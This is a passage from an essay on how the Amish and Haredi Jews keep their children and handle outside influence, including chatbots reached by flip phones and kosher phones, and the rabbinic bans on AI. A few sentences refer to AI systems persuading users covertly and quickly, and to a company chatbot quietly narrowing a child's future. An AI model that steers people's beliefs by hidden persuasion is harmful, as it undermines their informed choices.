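The Amish around Geauga County, Ohio, kept more of their children as they moved away from farming, though many people had expected them to lose more. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) used a 1993 directory to trace 3,768 adult children. About 30 percent of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, compared with about 5 percent of those born between 1958 and 1967. The youngest were only 25, so a few more may have left since, but most people who leave do so as young adults.

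The share of male household heads who farmed fell from 31 percent in 1973 to 17 percent in 1993. By then 60 percent worked in factories, lumber or construction, and the factory and lumber workers usually had some non-Amish colleagues. Their families were no more likely than farming families to have had a child leave. But earlier research in Lancaster County found that non-farmers' children were 5.7 times more likely to leave, so farming may have mattered more there.

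Wage work lets more children settle near their parents, because a wage earner needs only two to four acres, for the horses, while a farmer needs 40 to 60. In a Holmes County congregation, members who worked nearby or had parents or grown children in the congregation were less likely to leave it. Some churches have rules meant to keep work close to home. Swartzentrubers with outside jobs must generally work within a buggy ride, and at least one of their districts has limited the hourly wage that members may accept from non-Amish businesses.

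Greksa and Korbin suggest that leaving became much rarer because young people who know more about the outside world can compare the two lives better, and most prefer the Amish one. Hickey agrees that the outside world now looks more threatening to them, but adds that an eighth-grade education prepares people less and less for it. High retention probably reflects both an informed choice and the increasing difficulty of leaving, but retention figures cannot distinguish the two.

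Leaving also runs in families. At least one younger child left in 15 percent of Geauga families where the firstborn stayed, compared with 60 percent where the firstborn left. A sibling who has left can offer a place to stay and show that it is possible to manage outside. But the siblings also grew up in the same home, and something about it may have driven them all to leave.

### What makes leaving hard

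Amish children speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home, learn English for school and hear High German in church. The Amish need English to deal with outsiders, so the dialect does little to stop anyone from leaving. But it marks who belongs and makes joining harder. Of the 154 converts, 24 belonged to a small network of churches in Maine that worship in English.

Schooling is a bigger obstacle. It ends after eighth grade, at about 14, and most of it takes place in Amish schools. Someone who leaves can find work in construction, but has years of catching up to do before entering most professions. Anabaptist World's *With education, former Amish go far* (2026) describes Emma Miller's graduation from San Diego State University. When the president asked the graduates to stand and thank their parents, she sobbed because hers were not there. Hickey points out that nobody knows how much the eighth-grade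 limit adds to retention, because there are no Amish with a high-school education to compare them with.

The timing of baptism also matters. *Rumspringa*, or "running around", is a freer period that typically begins at 16, according to Amish America's *Can Amish leave and come back?* It is tamer than its reputation because most young people spend it with other Amish youths, and the Swartzentrubers normally do not let teenagers leave the community for it. It ends when they are baptized into the church or decide not to join. Those who want an Amish wedding have to join first.

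People who never join the church can expect less contact and help from their families. Those who join and then leave face shunning, which Greksa and Korbin say often isolates them completely. Someone with doubts therefore has good reason to leave as a young adult, before baptism, and to keep quiet about any doubts that arise later.

*Plain truth*, an article in WORLD, an evangelical magazine that sympathises with people who leave, tells of a Swartzentruber couple, Dan and Lena Schrock. Lena read a religious tract and became sure of her salvation, a belief that the Amish regard as prideful and that can be grounds for excommunication. Two of their daughters had already married Amish men and had children. The Schrocks engaged in moral reflection in the full sense, but to follow their new beliefs they had to say goodbye to these daughters and their families for good.

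The strictest Amish churches shun anyone who leaves for a more permissive Amish church, while others don't shun people who leave to join another Amish or Mennonite congregation.

Hickey compares the Amish with the Quakers, who once also dressed plainly and expelled members for breaking their rules. Quaker children were members by birth, so they had no free period and made no adult decision to join. Those expelled by a meeting often kept close ties with it and found they had lost little. Hickey thinks the Quakers were strict at the wrong age, and that Amish methods might have kept more of their young people. He admits this is conjecture, partly because the Quakers also differed less from their neighbours to begin with.

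Mutual aid is the more attractive reason to stay. Amish neighbours rebuild a burnt barn, help with hospital bills and care for old people at home. Members contribute labour and donations and in effect receive insurance, which they lose if they leave.

### The Social Security exemption

The Amish regard this care as a religious duty, and many see insurance, including the government's, as a way of shirking it. This belief became a legal problem in the mid-1950s, when Congress extended Social Security, the federal pension system, to self-employed farmers. Some Amish refused to pay the tax. In 1961 federal agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, during spring ploughing and sold them to cover his debt. The seizure brought the Amish a lot of public sympathy, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of groups like theirs from the tax.

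To qualify for the exemption, applicants must belong to a religious sect that opposes insurance, provides for its dependent members and has existed continuously since the end of 1950. They must also give up their own claim to benefits. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle an Amish employer to a similar exemption for his Amish workers. Congress granted one in 1988, but only where employer and worker both belong to such a sect, so Amish people who work in an outsider's factory still pay the tax.

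A community founded today could not meet the 1950 condition, however well it looked after its members. The exemption also makes leaving harder. Members earn no pension for years in which they don't contribute, so someone who leaves at 50 starts with little or no contribution record.

### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Schooling caused a more serious conflict. In 1968 three families in Green County, Wisconsin, kept their 14- and 15-year-old children out of high school, although state law required attendance until 16. A court fined each father five dollars. Two of the fathers, Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, were Old Order Amish, and the third, Adin Yutzy, belonged to a Conservative Amish Mennonite church. The Amish generally avoid going to court, so a committee of sympathetic outsiders founded by a Lutheran pastor organised the defence.

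The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers in 1972, holding in an opinion by Chief Justice Warren Burger that Wisconsin had violated their First Amendment right to the free exercise of religion. The fathers had shown that compulsory high school seriously threatened a sincere religious way of life. John Hostetler, a leading scholar of the Amish, had testified that it could eventually destroy their community. Wisconsin therefore needed a reason strong enough to outweigh the burden on their religion.

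Wisconsin argued that children need education to support themselves and take part in democracy. Burger replied that the Amish had supported themselves for centuries and trained their teenagers in practical work, and that one or two more years of school would add little. He considered it speculative that children who later left the community would be unable to cope.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children had religious rights of their own. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, had testified that going to high school was against her own beliefs, so Douglas accepted the ruling for her father. The other two children had not testified, and he wanted a lower court to hear from them first. He wrote that a child might hope to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that a parent who ends the child's schooling may permanently prevent that. Burger answered that the state had prosecuted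 the parents, and that nobody had shown any disagreement between them and their children.

Douglas was right that the children's wishes mattered, but asking them is a weak safeguard. A 15-year-old whose father is on trial has strong reasons to support him, and one who has attended only small rural schools may not know what she would be giving up.

The ruling also offers less protection to secular communities, because Burger stressed that the Amish claim was religious. He wrote that the Constitution would not have protected the Amish in the same way if they had simply rejected modern values, as Henry David Thoreau did when he went to live at Walden Pond. A secular group that wanted to protect its children from AI would be closer to Thoreau than to the Amish. It could still teach them at home, which every US state now allows under its own rules, but it would depend on legislators to keep that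 option.

Even religious groups cannot be sure of exemptions. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that neutral laws that apply to everyone generally need no religious exceptions, though it left *Yoder* standing. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), it relied heavily on *Yoder* in siding with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons with certain storybooks. The Amish did not face a government determined to assimilate them during these changes, so we cannot tell from their record how they would manage under one.

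### Do children have a right to an open future?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a worry like Douglas's in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A child cannot yet choose a career or a spouse, but adults can violate the child's future right to choose by removing the options before the child grows up. In his view, parents may raise children in their own faith but may not educate them so narrowly that they are fit for only one way of life.

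Claudia Mills replied in a 2003 article that no upbringing keeps every option open. A teenager who spends four years in a carpenter's workshop loses some possibilities and gains others, and so does one who spends them in high school. This is a good objection to maximising children's options, but it is less effective against a more modest version of Feinberg's view, that children need enough education to be able to choose among several quite different lives. Eight grades and a trade might be enough for someone who wants to build houses, but hardly for someone who wants to be a doctor.

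Other writers defend the group. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), William Galston argued that a liberal state should protect diverse ways of life, including those that put little value on questioning one's beliefs. He thought that forcing every child to learn to live an examined life would impose one group's ideal on everyone else. Chandran Kukathas went further in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), arguing that a community may largely run its own affairs as long as members are free to leave, even if they lose a great deal by leaving.

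Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as being free to leave. Galston later set out more demanding conditions than Kukathas did, requiring that people know about other ways of life, can assess them, are free from brainwashing and can take part in at least some of those ways of life. The Amish do fairly well on the first condition, since they live among outsiders and many work with them. They do less well on the last because their schooling ends at eighth grade. The other two are harder to judge, and the threat of hell counts against the strictest churches on both.

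Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that exit is often least available to the people who most need it, especially girls, whose upbringing may prepare them only for marriage. Amish men and women had left at similar rates in Geauga (8.5 and 8.0 percent), but men were about twice as likely to leave in the large Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana. Even equal rates would not prove that women were as free to leave as men, since women might have had more reason to go.

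Persuasive AI complicates Feinberg's argument against a closed upbringing, which holds mainly if an ordinary upbringing leaves children freer. If a child's main confidant from the age of four were a company's chatbot, an ordinary upbringing might also narrow the child's future, in ways the parents could not see. This could justify sheltering young children from such systems, but not ending their education at 14 or cutting off those who leave.

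A sanctuary that raised children could, like the Amish, ask them to decide as adults whether to stay, but make the choice fairer. It could teach them to the standard that outside colleges and employers expect, give them a long stay elsewhere before they choose, set aside money for those who leave, and let families stay in touch with them. More children would probably leave, and a sanctuary with smaller families than the Amish could lose fewer of them without shrinking. By the same arithmetic as before, a community with three children per woman would have to keep about 68 percent of them to maintain its population. With two per woman, it would slowly shrink even if nobody left.

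## How outside influence, including chatbots, reaches the Amish

Someone can stay in the Amish church for life and still get many opinions on money, medicine or politics from outsiders, so high retention does not show that the Amish hear little from outside. Some members now consult chatbots too.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

*Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (Erik German, New York Magazine, May 2026) is a report from Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. It focuses on the Wengerds, an extended family German describes as early adopters. Daniel Wengerd, a business owner and minister in an Old Order church, helped his congregation decide which technologies to allow. The congregation forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar electricity and internet access through a religious filter.

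The family uses generative AI mostly for work. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Dupré lists emails, contracts and spreadsheets among the uses German reported, and says that nobody German spoke to had a smartphone. Their internet access was heavily filtered and almost entirely limited to the workplace.

Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old Amish man, used a chatbot through his flip phone. His employer, a concrete contractor, had asked him to research an excavating machine. Lewis had no computer handy and his church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT and put his questions to a synthetic voice. German, whom the piece quotes at length, had never heard of the number. He tried it later and hung up when the voice began to spook him.

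Few Amish people seem to do any of this. The historian Marcus Yoder, of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimated for German that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10 percent of those who do have tried generative AI. For a settlement of about 40,000 people, this gives an upper limit of:

40,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2,000 people

That is 5 percent of the settlement. About half of any Amish population is under 18, so if few children use AI, the limit is nearer 1,000. But these figures are one man's estimates, not survey results. Amish America is unsure how they account for young people, some of whom can get a smartphone more easily than their parents can. They also leave out anyone who has no internet access but calls a chatbot by telephone. There may not be many such callers yet. An Amish woman who commented on the Amish America article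 had never heard of the phone number either.

### Why a rule about devices let the chatbot in

When churches first allowed flip phones, the voice on the other end was nearly always a person or a recording. Lewis broke no rule about phones, but his church may never have considered whether members should use them to talk to chatbots.

When a church forbids a device, it usually wants to keep out a service it considers harmful, such as the open internet. This is sensible while the service needs that device, but the rule fails when a company offers the same service through a machine the church already allows. Members can then use the service without buying anything or asking permission, and the next council has no new device to discuss.

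Churches had a milder version of this problem when the mobile phones they had tolerated gained cameras and internet access. At least members had to buy a new phone to get those features. An old flip phone can reach a better chatbot every year, because all the changes happen on the company's computers. An internet filter doesn't help, since the call never passes through it. The shared black-box phone could presumably carry the call too, though other people would overhear it. (Haredi Jews have also had to deal with AI by telephone, and some of their phones can call only approved numbers.)

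The historian Dixie Dillon Lane suggests a different kind of rule in *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, a Front Porch Republic essay prompted by Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. She doubts that she could judge every new form of AI as it appears, even with a community's help, so she would rather decide about a whole category first, such as AI in schools, and consider exceptions afterwards. Her example is the Amish rule on cars, where churches first ruled out owning and driving them and could then take their time deciding when a member might ride in one.

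A church could follow this advice by forbidding members to consult any machine that holds a conversation, whatever device it comes through. That would cover Lewis's call. The rule would be harder to enforce than the one on cars, because a call to a chatbot looks like any other call. The church would depend mostly on members' honesty. The rule would also miss cases where members do not know they are dealing with AI, such as when it writes a supplier's email or answers a customer service line.

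### Why some Amish think limited use is harmless

The Wengerds have thought about the risks. Lewis's 19-year-old brother John, who sells chickens and manages property, told German that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions for half an hour, so "the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips." At home he is riding a horse or feeding chickens instead.

Ian Wengerd, a cousin, began testing AI soon after it came out and gradually concluded that it could be a good thing. His metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people and does some work for state and federal agencies. He said he would have to close it if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. In his defence, Daniel says his church still respects its traditions and chooses what to admit: "We're not just opening the door to anything."

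John has the strongest argument about influence. A person who asks a chatbot about contracts all day, and never about religion or marriage, gives it few chances to change his values. This is partly why hidden persuasion had little effect in the eight-week experiment. Talking to the chatbot by telephone may also help, because a spoken reply cannot deliver claims as fast as the written replies that beat the elite debaters. But a friendly voice may win trust in ways that text does not.

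But John's safeguard works only if AI stays at work, and people can carry a flip phone home. Daniel had already used a chatbot for something more personal, to help him write a Valentine to his wife, Mary Ellen. She found it so eloquent that she asked whether ChatGPT had written it, and the family still teases him about it. She caught him because she knows how he writes. A customer or a distant cousin might not have noticed.

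The other arguments are weaker on this point. Ian may well be right that his company needs AI, but a tool people need can still influence them. None of the three men seems to have worried much that a chatbot might gradually change their beliefs. Their concerns are closer to those their churches have long had about phones, such as temptation, distraction and lost time at home.

### Influence through people and paper

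Work brings far more Amish people into contact with outside ideas than AI does. In 2020 Steven Nolt said that a third of Lancaster County's Amish still farmed (Peaceful Societies, 2020). Many of the rest deal with outsiders every day. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) describes Moses Smucker, who ran a sandwich shop in a Philadelphia market that served office workers and tourists. He travelled there from Lancaster County six days a week in a hired vehicle. He found the city very fast-paced, and driving his horse when he got home slowed him down again.

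Smucker may well have benefited from using a horse, but the rule against owning cars also put him in a vehicle with a driver for hours every week. Drivers are an unusually good route for outside opinions because they are often regular acquaintances, the journeys are long, and nobody regards a chat on the way to work as a use of technology.

Employers and customers can also bring AI's influence to people, even those who never use it. Lewis called the chatbot because his employer had asked him to find something out. A worker whose foreman plans the day with AI follows its suggestions whether or not he knows their source, and a shopkeeper may get a complaint or a contract that a customer's chatbot wrote.

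Business software is a more limited route for outside influence for now. The Lancaster deli owner who kept his accounts with pencil and paper told Michigan Public that he would love to have QuickBooks, an accounting program. A 68-year-old cabinetmaker in the 2017 report already ran a computer-guided saw. Neither tool exposes its user to many ideas about how to live. But a program that drafts replies to customers could affect how an owner treats people, and its maker could add a chatbot in an update.

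The cabinetmaker's wife, Lizzie, was more worried about phones, which she said people were treating "like they are gods". Other Amish people feared that computers and social media would lead young people to form close friendships outside the community. Teenagers who give up their phone at baptism may keep those friends and some of the opinions they picked up from them.

Newspapers and mail reach even people who avoid screens. *The Plain Communities Business Exchange* has carried advertisements for the black-box phone and a word processor, reproduced in the MIT Press Reader, so members can learn about new devices from their sellers. Catalogues, health newsletters and political leaflets, which anyone can now write with AI, can arrive by post in even the strictest household.

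### The campaigns for Amish votes

Outside influence on the Amish can rarely be measured, but political campaigns have openly tried to change what members do, and researchers have counted the results. Most Amish people do not vote. Nolt and the political scientist Kyle Kopko explain why in RealClearPennsylvania's *The True Story of Pennsylvania's Amish Vote* (2026). The Amish distinguish between the kingdom of God and the kingdoms of this world, and many think voting belongs to the second. As pacifists, some do not want to help choose a commander-in-chief. Some also fear that if they tell the government what to do, it may start telling them what to do. In the Lancaster settlement, though, members decide for themselves whether to vote.

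*Plain Politics* (Kopko, 2022) reports that political operatives made significant efforts to win Amish votes in 2004, 2016 and 2020. In 2024, Republican organisers used methods that did not require the Amish to own a screen. They met people at local fairs, put up billboards, bought advertisements and taught people about mail-in ballots (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2024).

Nolt, Kopko and their students measure turnout by matching names on voter rolls with those in Amish church directories. They found 1,342 Amish voters in Lancaster County in 2004, 1,019 in 2016, 2,940 in 2020 and 2,568 in 2024. Their research, as quoted by Raw Story, shows that the share of the county's Amish adults who voted fell from 18.17 percent in 2020 to 14.68 percent in 2024. Social media posts before the 2024 election had claimed that as many as 180,000 Amish people had registered in the county, nearly twice the Amish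 population of the whole state, including children.

Turnout nearly tripled between 2016 and 2020, but these counts don't show how much of the rise was due to the campaign and how much to the pandemic. In 2024 turnout fell despite another drive, though it might have fallen further without one. Of the 4,454 Amish people who had registered by then, 1,886 did not vote, so registering evidently takes less conviction than voting. A review on Peaceful Societies of an article about the 2004 election suggests that press attention to the "Amish vote" may also have helped to reduce it.

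A campaign can reach the Amish through people they have reason to trust, as in northern Indiana. Joanna King, a Republican state representative there, lived in an Amish family until her parents left the church when she was in third grade, and she speaks Pennsylvania Dutch. She told Gerber (2026), in *The Amish have historically never voted. That’s changing in Indiana*, that hardly any Amish people in the area would have considered voting before 2020. Then the governor briefly banned religious gatherings because of COVID, and Amish people called her to ask whether the government could do that. Some bishops have since stopped telling members not to vote.

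King and Brad Rogers, an Elkhart County commissioner, now visit bishops to ask them to encourage voting. They also help members register. Rogers estimates that around 10 percent vote in some districts, and he told Gerber that they probably use mail-in ballots to avoid being seen at the polls. This resembles the problem with mobile phones, because the church cannot discuss a ballot it does not know about. It can still discuss the campaign, since politicians come to the bishop's door and members know the religious argument against voting.

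Turnout also measures only whether people vote, not what they believe or why. About 95 percent of registered Amish voters in Lancaster County chose the Republican Party. Their own values may have led them to that view, or they may have absorbed it from conservative neighbours, or both. Members who never vote may hold the same opinions, which turnout figures would miss.

### Doubts about vaccines

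The spread of beliefs about vaccines has been much harder for churches to notice. Amish churches generally do not forbid vaccination, so parents decide for themselves and a council has no particular reason to discuss it. For *Underimmunization in Ohio's Amish* (2011), Wenger, McManus and colleagues surveyed 359 Amish parents in Holmes County. Fourteen percent said none of their children had received any vaccine, and most of these parents gave fear of side effects as their main reason. Scott, Stein and colleagues surveyed the settlement again in 2020 for *Vaccination patterns of the northeast Ohio Amish revisited* (2021), and 59 percent of 391 respondents said they did not vaccinate their children. Only 39 percent of the families they wrote to replied, and the two surveys may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

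Low vaccination had already led to a serious outbreak in 2014, when Amish men returning from relief work in the Philippines brought measles to Ohio. In *A Measles Outbreak in an Underimmunized Amish Community in Ohio*, Gastañaduy, Budd and colleagues (2016) counted 383 cases in four months, 99 percent of them among the Amish. They estimated that 14 percent of people in the affected Amish households had received at least one dose of the vaccine, compared with more than 88 percent of other Ohioans.

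Amish doubts about COVID vaccines seem to come partly from outside. In June 2021 John Seewer reported for the Associated Press that just 14 percent of Holmes County's residents were fully vaccinated. Donald Kraybill told him that the Amish were picking up their objections from their "English" neighbours, not from television or the internet. The figures fit this, since vaccination was also low among the neighbours. About half the county is Amish, so even if no Amish person was vaccinated, only about 28 percent of the other residents were, compared with around 46 percent nationally.

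Measles vaccination fits less well. Most other Ohioans had their children vaccinated, so the Amish were not simply copying them. The most conservative Amish groups also refused vaccines more often in the 2020 survey, though they probably have the least contact with outsiders. Some of the fear must have grown inside the community, where relatives can quickly spread a story about a child who fell ill after an injection. Outside doubts may have spread easily because they matched what many parents already suspected, much as the AI appeals for petition signatures worked mainly on sympathisers.

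Health workers vaccinated more than 10,000 people during the measles outbreak, which suggests that many families were willing to reconsider vaccination once their neighbours had measles. The 2020 survey suggests that this willingness did not last.

A driver who gets health advice from a chatbot could repeat it to Amish passengers, who would hear it as a neighbour's opinion. No rule about machines would apply. The church could discuss the advice on its merits, but it would have no reason to suspect AI was the source unless someone asked the driver where he had heard it.

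## Haredi Jews: filtered phones and the bans on AI

Haredi Jews can use their rabbinically approved phones to call the same chatbot that a young Amish man called from his flip phone. Haredi rabbis have responded with bans, plans for a day of fasting and a search for phones that block chatbot numbers. No other opt-out community appears to have worked as hard to keep AI out, so the Haredi experience is the best available evidence on whether a community can.

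Haredim follow Jewish law, or halacha, strictly and ask rabbis to rule on many everyday questions. They include the Hasidic groups, each led by a rebbe, and the "Lithuanian" communities, which centre on yeshivas, academies where men study the Torah and its commentaries. Others are Sephardic Haredim, whose families mostly came from the Middle East and North Africa. No central body governs them all. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts the Israeli Haredi population at about 1.45 million, or 14 percent of the country. Women have 6.5 children on average, slightly more than Amish women do. Other large communities live in New York and New Jersey.

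### From banning the internet to filtering it

In January 2000, according to an essay in the Jewish journal Sapir, 29 Haredi rabbis banned the internet as the greatest menace Jewish culture had ever faced. The ban did not hold. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 analysis by Shlomo Black for the security research institute INSS, describes what followed in Israel. As more people needed the internet, rabbis let individuals use it for work, under restrictions. Private companies then began selling filtered connections for home computers and phones. In 2014 two leading rabbis, Kanievsky and Karelitz, allowed filtered internet on mobile phones for earning a living.

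American Haredim followed a similar path. In May 2012 about 40,000 men filled Citi Field, a New York baseball stadium, to hear rabbis condemn the internet. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies New York's Haredi communities, told the Forward that the original goal was a total ban. The leaders quickly realised this was impossible and settled for filters (Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*). A small industry then grew up to sell devices that filtered the internet or had no browser.

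People disagree about how well filtering has worked, even when they use the same figures. In a 2020 government survey, 61 percent of Israeli Haredim used the internet. Yoaz Hendel, then the communications minister, took this as a sign that the rabbis had lost touch with their followers. Black points out that 70 percent had no mobile phone with internet access and 85 percent stayed off social networks. A research company found that about 78 percent of home connections had filters. Black concludes that most users were following the conditions their rabbis had set.

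Later figures mostly support Black. Cahaner and Malach report that 69 percent of Haredim now use the internet, up from 28 percent in 2008, compared with 94 percent of other Israeli Jews. But only 39 percent of Haredim use WhatsApp, compared with 88 percent of other Jews, according to Israel National News' *Working haredim*. So many Haredim have come online without joining most of the conversations there. The true figures may be higher, because people who hide a phone from their neighbours may also hide it from a survey.

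### How kosher phones work

The basic kosher phone makes calls but has no text messages, camera, video, radio or internet. Some later models add email, WhatsApp and a list of approved websites for people who need them at work. In Israel, the Rabbinical Committee for Communications developed the phones with the mobile companies, which assign the phones their own ranges of numbers. The communications ministry approved the arrangement in 2007.

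Because the phones have their own numbers, the committee can stop them from calling numbers it objects to. Anyone who sees the number can also tell which kind of phone its owner has. RNS's *Israel's new policy on 'kosher cellphones' is an abomination for Haredi rabbis* describes how communities use this. Schools refuse children whose parents have no approved number, and Haredi newspapers may not carry advertisements that send readers to ordinary numbers. A man with an unapproved phone cannot count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, and families that use smartphones have trouble arranging marriages for their children. Haredi schools can tell from an enrolment form which kind of phone a parent has, whereas Amish bishops complained that they did not know who had a mobile phone.

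Members understand how much depends on the numbers. Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann (2025), in *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, analysed 1,905 posts on a Haredi online forum after the government announced a reform that would have let people keep a kosher number when they switched to an ordinary phone. The people posting treated phone numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power. (They were all online, so they may not have been typical.)

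Hendel adopted the reform in 2022, arguing that the kosher phone system was a monopoly outside the law. One rabbi called the reform worse than the Holocaust, and rioters wrecked shops in Jerusalem that sold smartphones. Two years later the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law that again makes people give up a kosher number if they switch to an ordinary phone. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Series of controversial laws pass in legislative blitz ahead of summer recess*, supporters say the law protects a choice many people want to make, while opponents say it lets the committee pressure those who don't. The article reports that the committee supervises about 600,000 people.

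In July 2026 the Knesset also required public bodies to send voice messages to people whose phones cannot receive digital messages, so that these people do not miss deadlines or lose rights (Arutz 7's *Good News for Owners of Kosher Phones* (2026)). The Israeli system therefore needs phone companies to run it and a sympathetic parliament to protect it, and a small group that wanted to keep AI out would probably have neither.

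### The blocked helplines

The Rabbinical Committee can block helplines as well as chatbots' numbers. It blocked phone-sex services, as most users presumably wanted. According to RNS, it also blocked government welfare agencies, support centres for victims of sexual and domestic violence, and organisations that help people leave the community.

Some Haredim have gone to court over this. In one suit, the plaintiffs' lawyer called the blocking arbitrary because some phone companies connected callers to the helplines and others did not (Somfalvi and Lukash, *'Kosher' phones blocking sex abuse helplines*). In a similar dispute, the communications ministry replied that the committee chooses the numbers on behalf of the Haredi public and with its consent (Ynetnews, *'Kosher phone' blocks crisis hotlines*).

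The dispute returned in 2026, when Army Radio reported that phone companies had blocked tens of thousands of numbers on kosher phones. The Jerusalem Post says the blocking affected about half a million Haredim, and that the blocked numbers included those of a psychiatric hotline for suicide prevention, the Child Welfare Council and an organisation for disabled soldiers. One of the companies, Rami Levy Communications, denied any part in the decisions. It said that subscribers sign an agreement letting the committee block numbers at its discretion, and that the company regularly publishes the list.

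Consent given this way is weak. A mother who must have a kosher number to enrol her children cannot easily refuse the agreement, and she is unlikely to study the list of blocked numbers before she needs one. Shlomit, a Haredi mother of eight, told RNS that she usually accepts the rabbis' decisions, but that there is violence in the community and many women keep a second phone. Esty Shushan, who founded a Haredi feminist organisation, also opposes blocking emergency numbers. But she wishes she did not need her own smartphone, and she admires her community's attempt to live more simply. Her position suggests that a community could keep its limits on phones and still let people call for help.

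### The second phone

In August 2026, Israel's High Court considered whether regional radio stations, some with Haredi audiences, could broadcast beyond their assigned areas. Isaac Amit, the president of the Supreme Court, remarked during the case that people with a kosher phone in one pocket often have another phone in the other. He added that, from what people say, a large share of Haredim own two: "One kosher phone to show off, and one real phone." The Haredi party Shas accused him of "brazen mockery" of people who choose to raise their children in a protected environment (Israel National News' *‘Brazen mockery’* (2026)).

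Several people complained to the ombudsman for judges, and Amit apologised. Tova Tzimuki (2026) reports in Ynet's *Kosher Phone in One Pocket, Smartphone in the Other* that Amit said the number of phones was a factual question that could matter to the case. He said "show off" referred to a view he had heard from Haredim themselves, that people should display a kosher phone as a kind of identity tag.

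Nobody seems to know how many Haredim have a second phone, and Amit gave no figure. Readers of the Haredi news site Kikar HaShabbat argued about it in the comments on Hezki Stern's report on the hearing (2026). One put the share at 80 percent. Another said the practice exists but is far from universal, and that someone who keeps a smartphone for work may not use it for much else.

If the kosher phone is partly a sign of membership, like the Amish buggy, it can help hold a community together even if some owners secretly carry a second, unfiltered phone. It does much less to keep out influence, because those owners can see on the second phone whatever the first one blocks, and they can't discuss what they find without admitting that they have it.

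Fader spent five years with people in this position for her book *Hidden Heretics* (2020). They were married Haredi men and women in New York who no longer believed that God gave the Torah at Mount Sinai. They explored the secular world in secret, online and in person, but kept up appearances because they could lose their families if they were open about it. In a survey of retention, they would all count as successes. Their lives also show that moral reflection can go on inside a closed community, even about its most important beliefs, though it was hard on them because they could tell hardly anyone that they had changed their minds.

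### Rulings on AI since 2023

Rabbis began to ban chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2023 more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver Hasidim, a traditionalist group based in New Square, New York, forbade the use of AI "in any shape and form, even by phone" (JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*). That June, according to Sapir, 25 prominent rabbis signed a broader proclamation against chatbots, which they called a source of heresy. Both rulings treated AI as a source of forbidden material, much as earlier rulings had treated the open internet, though the Skver rabbis also foresaw that people might reach it by telephone.

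By mid-January 2026, the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim had set conditions for using AI. Their committee on media allows adults to use it for specific information they need, for a limited time, and tells them to check that the results are accurate and fit religious values. It warns them not to ask about halacha because the systems sometimes invent sources. Teenagers may not use AI themselves, even with their parents in the room. If they need something from it, a parent asks and passes on a suitable answer. Young women who have finished seminary and are studying or training for work may use it under their parents' supervision (Israel National News).

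These are the most detailed conditions in any of the rulings, and they cover the user's purpose and age as well as the device. Having a parent pass on the answers slows the conversation, which matters because much of AI's advantage over human persuaders came from the speed and volume of its replies. The parent also sees the question, which protects a child who wants help with a science project, but a child with religious doubts or a problem at home will probably not ask.

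On 4 January 2026 Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, gathered more than a dozen senior rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey. They represented four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas. They had learned that people could call AI services from phones with no internet connection. In Israel the Rabbinical Committee could block these services' numbers, but the United States had no equivalent, according to Israel National News. The rabbis decided to hold a communal fast and to try to ban AI texting services or promote phones that block them.

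*The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) points out that the decision bound only the groups represented there, and that some other Haredim mocked it. Some joked that the rabbis had called the first "AI-generated fast". But technical measures came quickly, and by 20 February several makers of kosher phones had blocked chatbots on at least some models, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) in Let's Talk Tech, a newsletter for Haredi teachers. The newsletter advised yeshivas that blocking a short list of numbers on their own lines would solve most of the problem, but admitted that anyone can set up a new number that forwards calls to a chatbot, and that nobody can keep track of them all.

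The Gur Hasidim, one of the largest groups in Israel, issued a stricter ruling before the end of April. Senior Gur rabbis in Israel, Britain and the United States forbade any "dialogue" with AI, by phone or computer, even for work. They called the danger "more severe than the completely open internet" and extended the ban to automated customer service that uses AI. Members may still use tools that only produce something, such as an image, if the group's supervisory centre approves them (Israel National News).

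Gur's rule is the clearest attempt so far to ban an influence instead of a machine. It distinguishes conversing with AI from using its output, so it covers a chatbot on any device, including one reached by telephone, which Amish phone rules did not anticipate. But members can obey it only when they know they are dealing with AI.

In May 2026 the Satmar Rebbe, the head of another large Hasidic group, gave an emergency address broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world. He said any phone in the home, even a kosher one, could connect to AI in a moment. Families had been able to keep computers, videos and smartphones out of the house, he said, but "this time there is no such solution", and parents could not supervise AI use. He told his followers to avoid any device that gives access to AI, and ordered anyone who knew of a user to report that person to the institution they belonged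 to (Israel National News).

The duty to report may make AI's influence harder to deal with. Someone troubled by what a chatbot said would benefit from talking it over with a friend or teacher, who might point out a mistake. But if every listener has to report the conversation, the user has a strong reason to discuss it only with the chatbot.

### The rabbis' reasons

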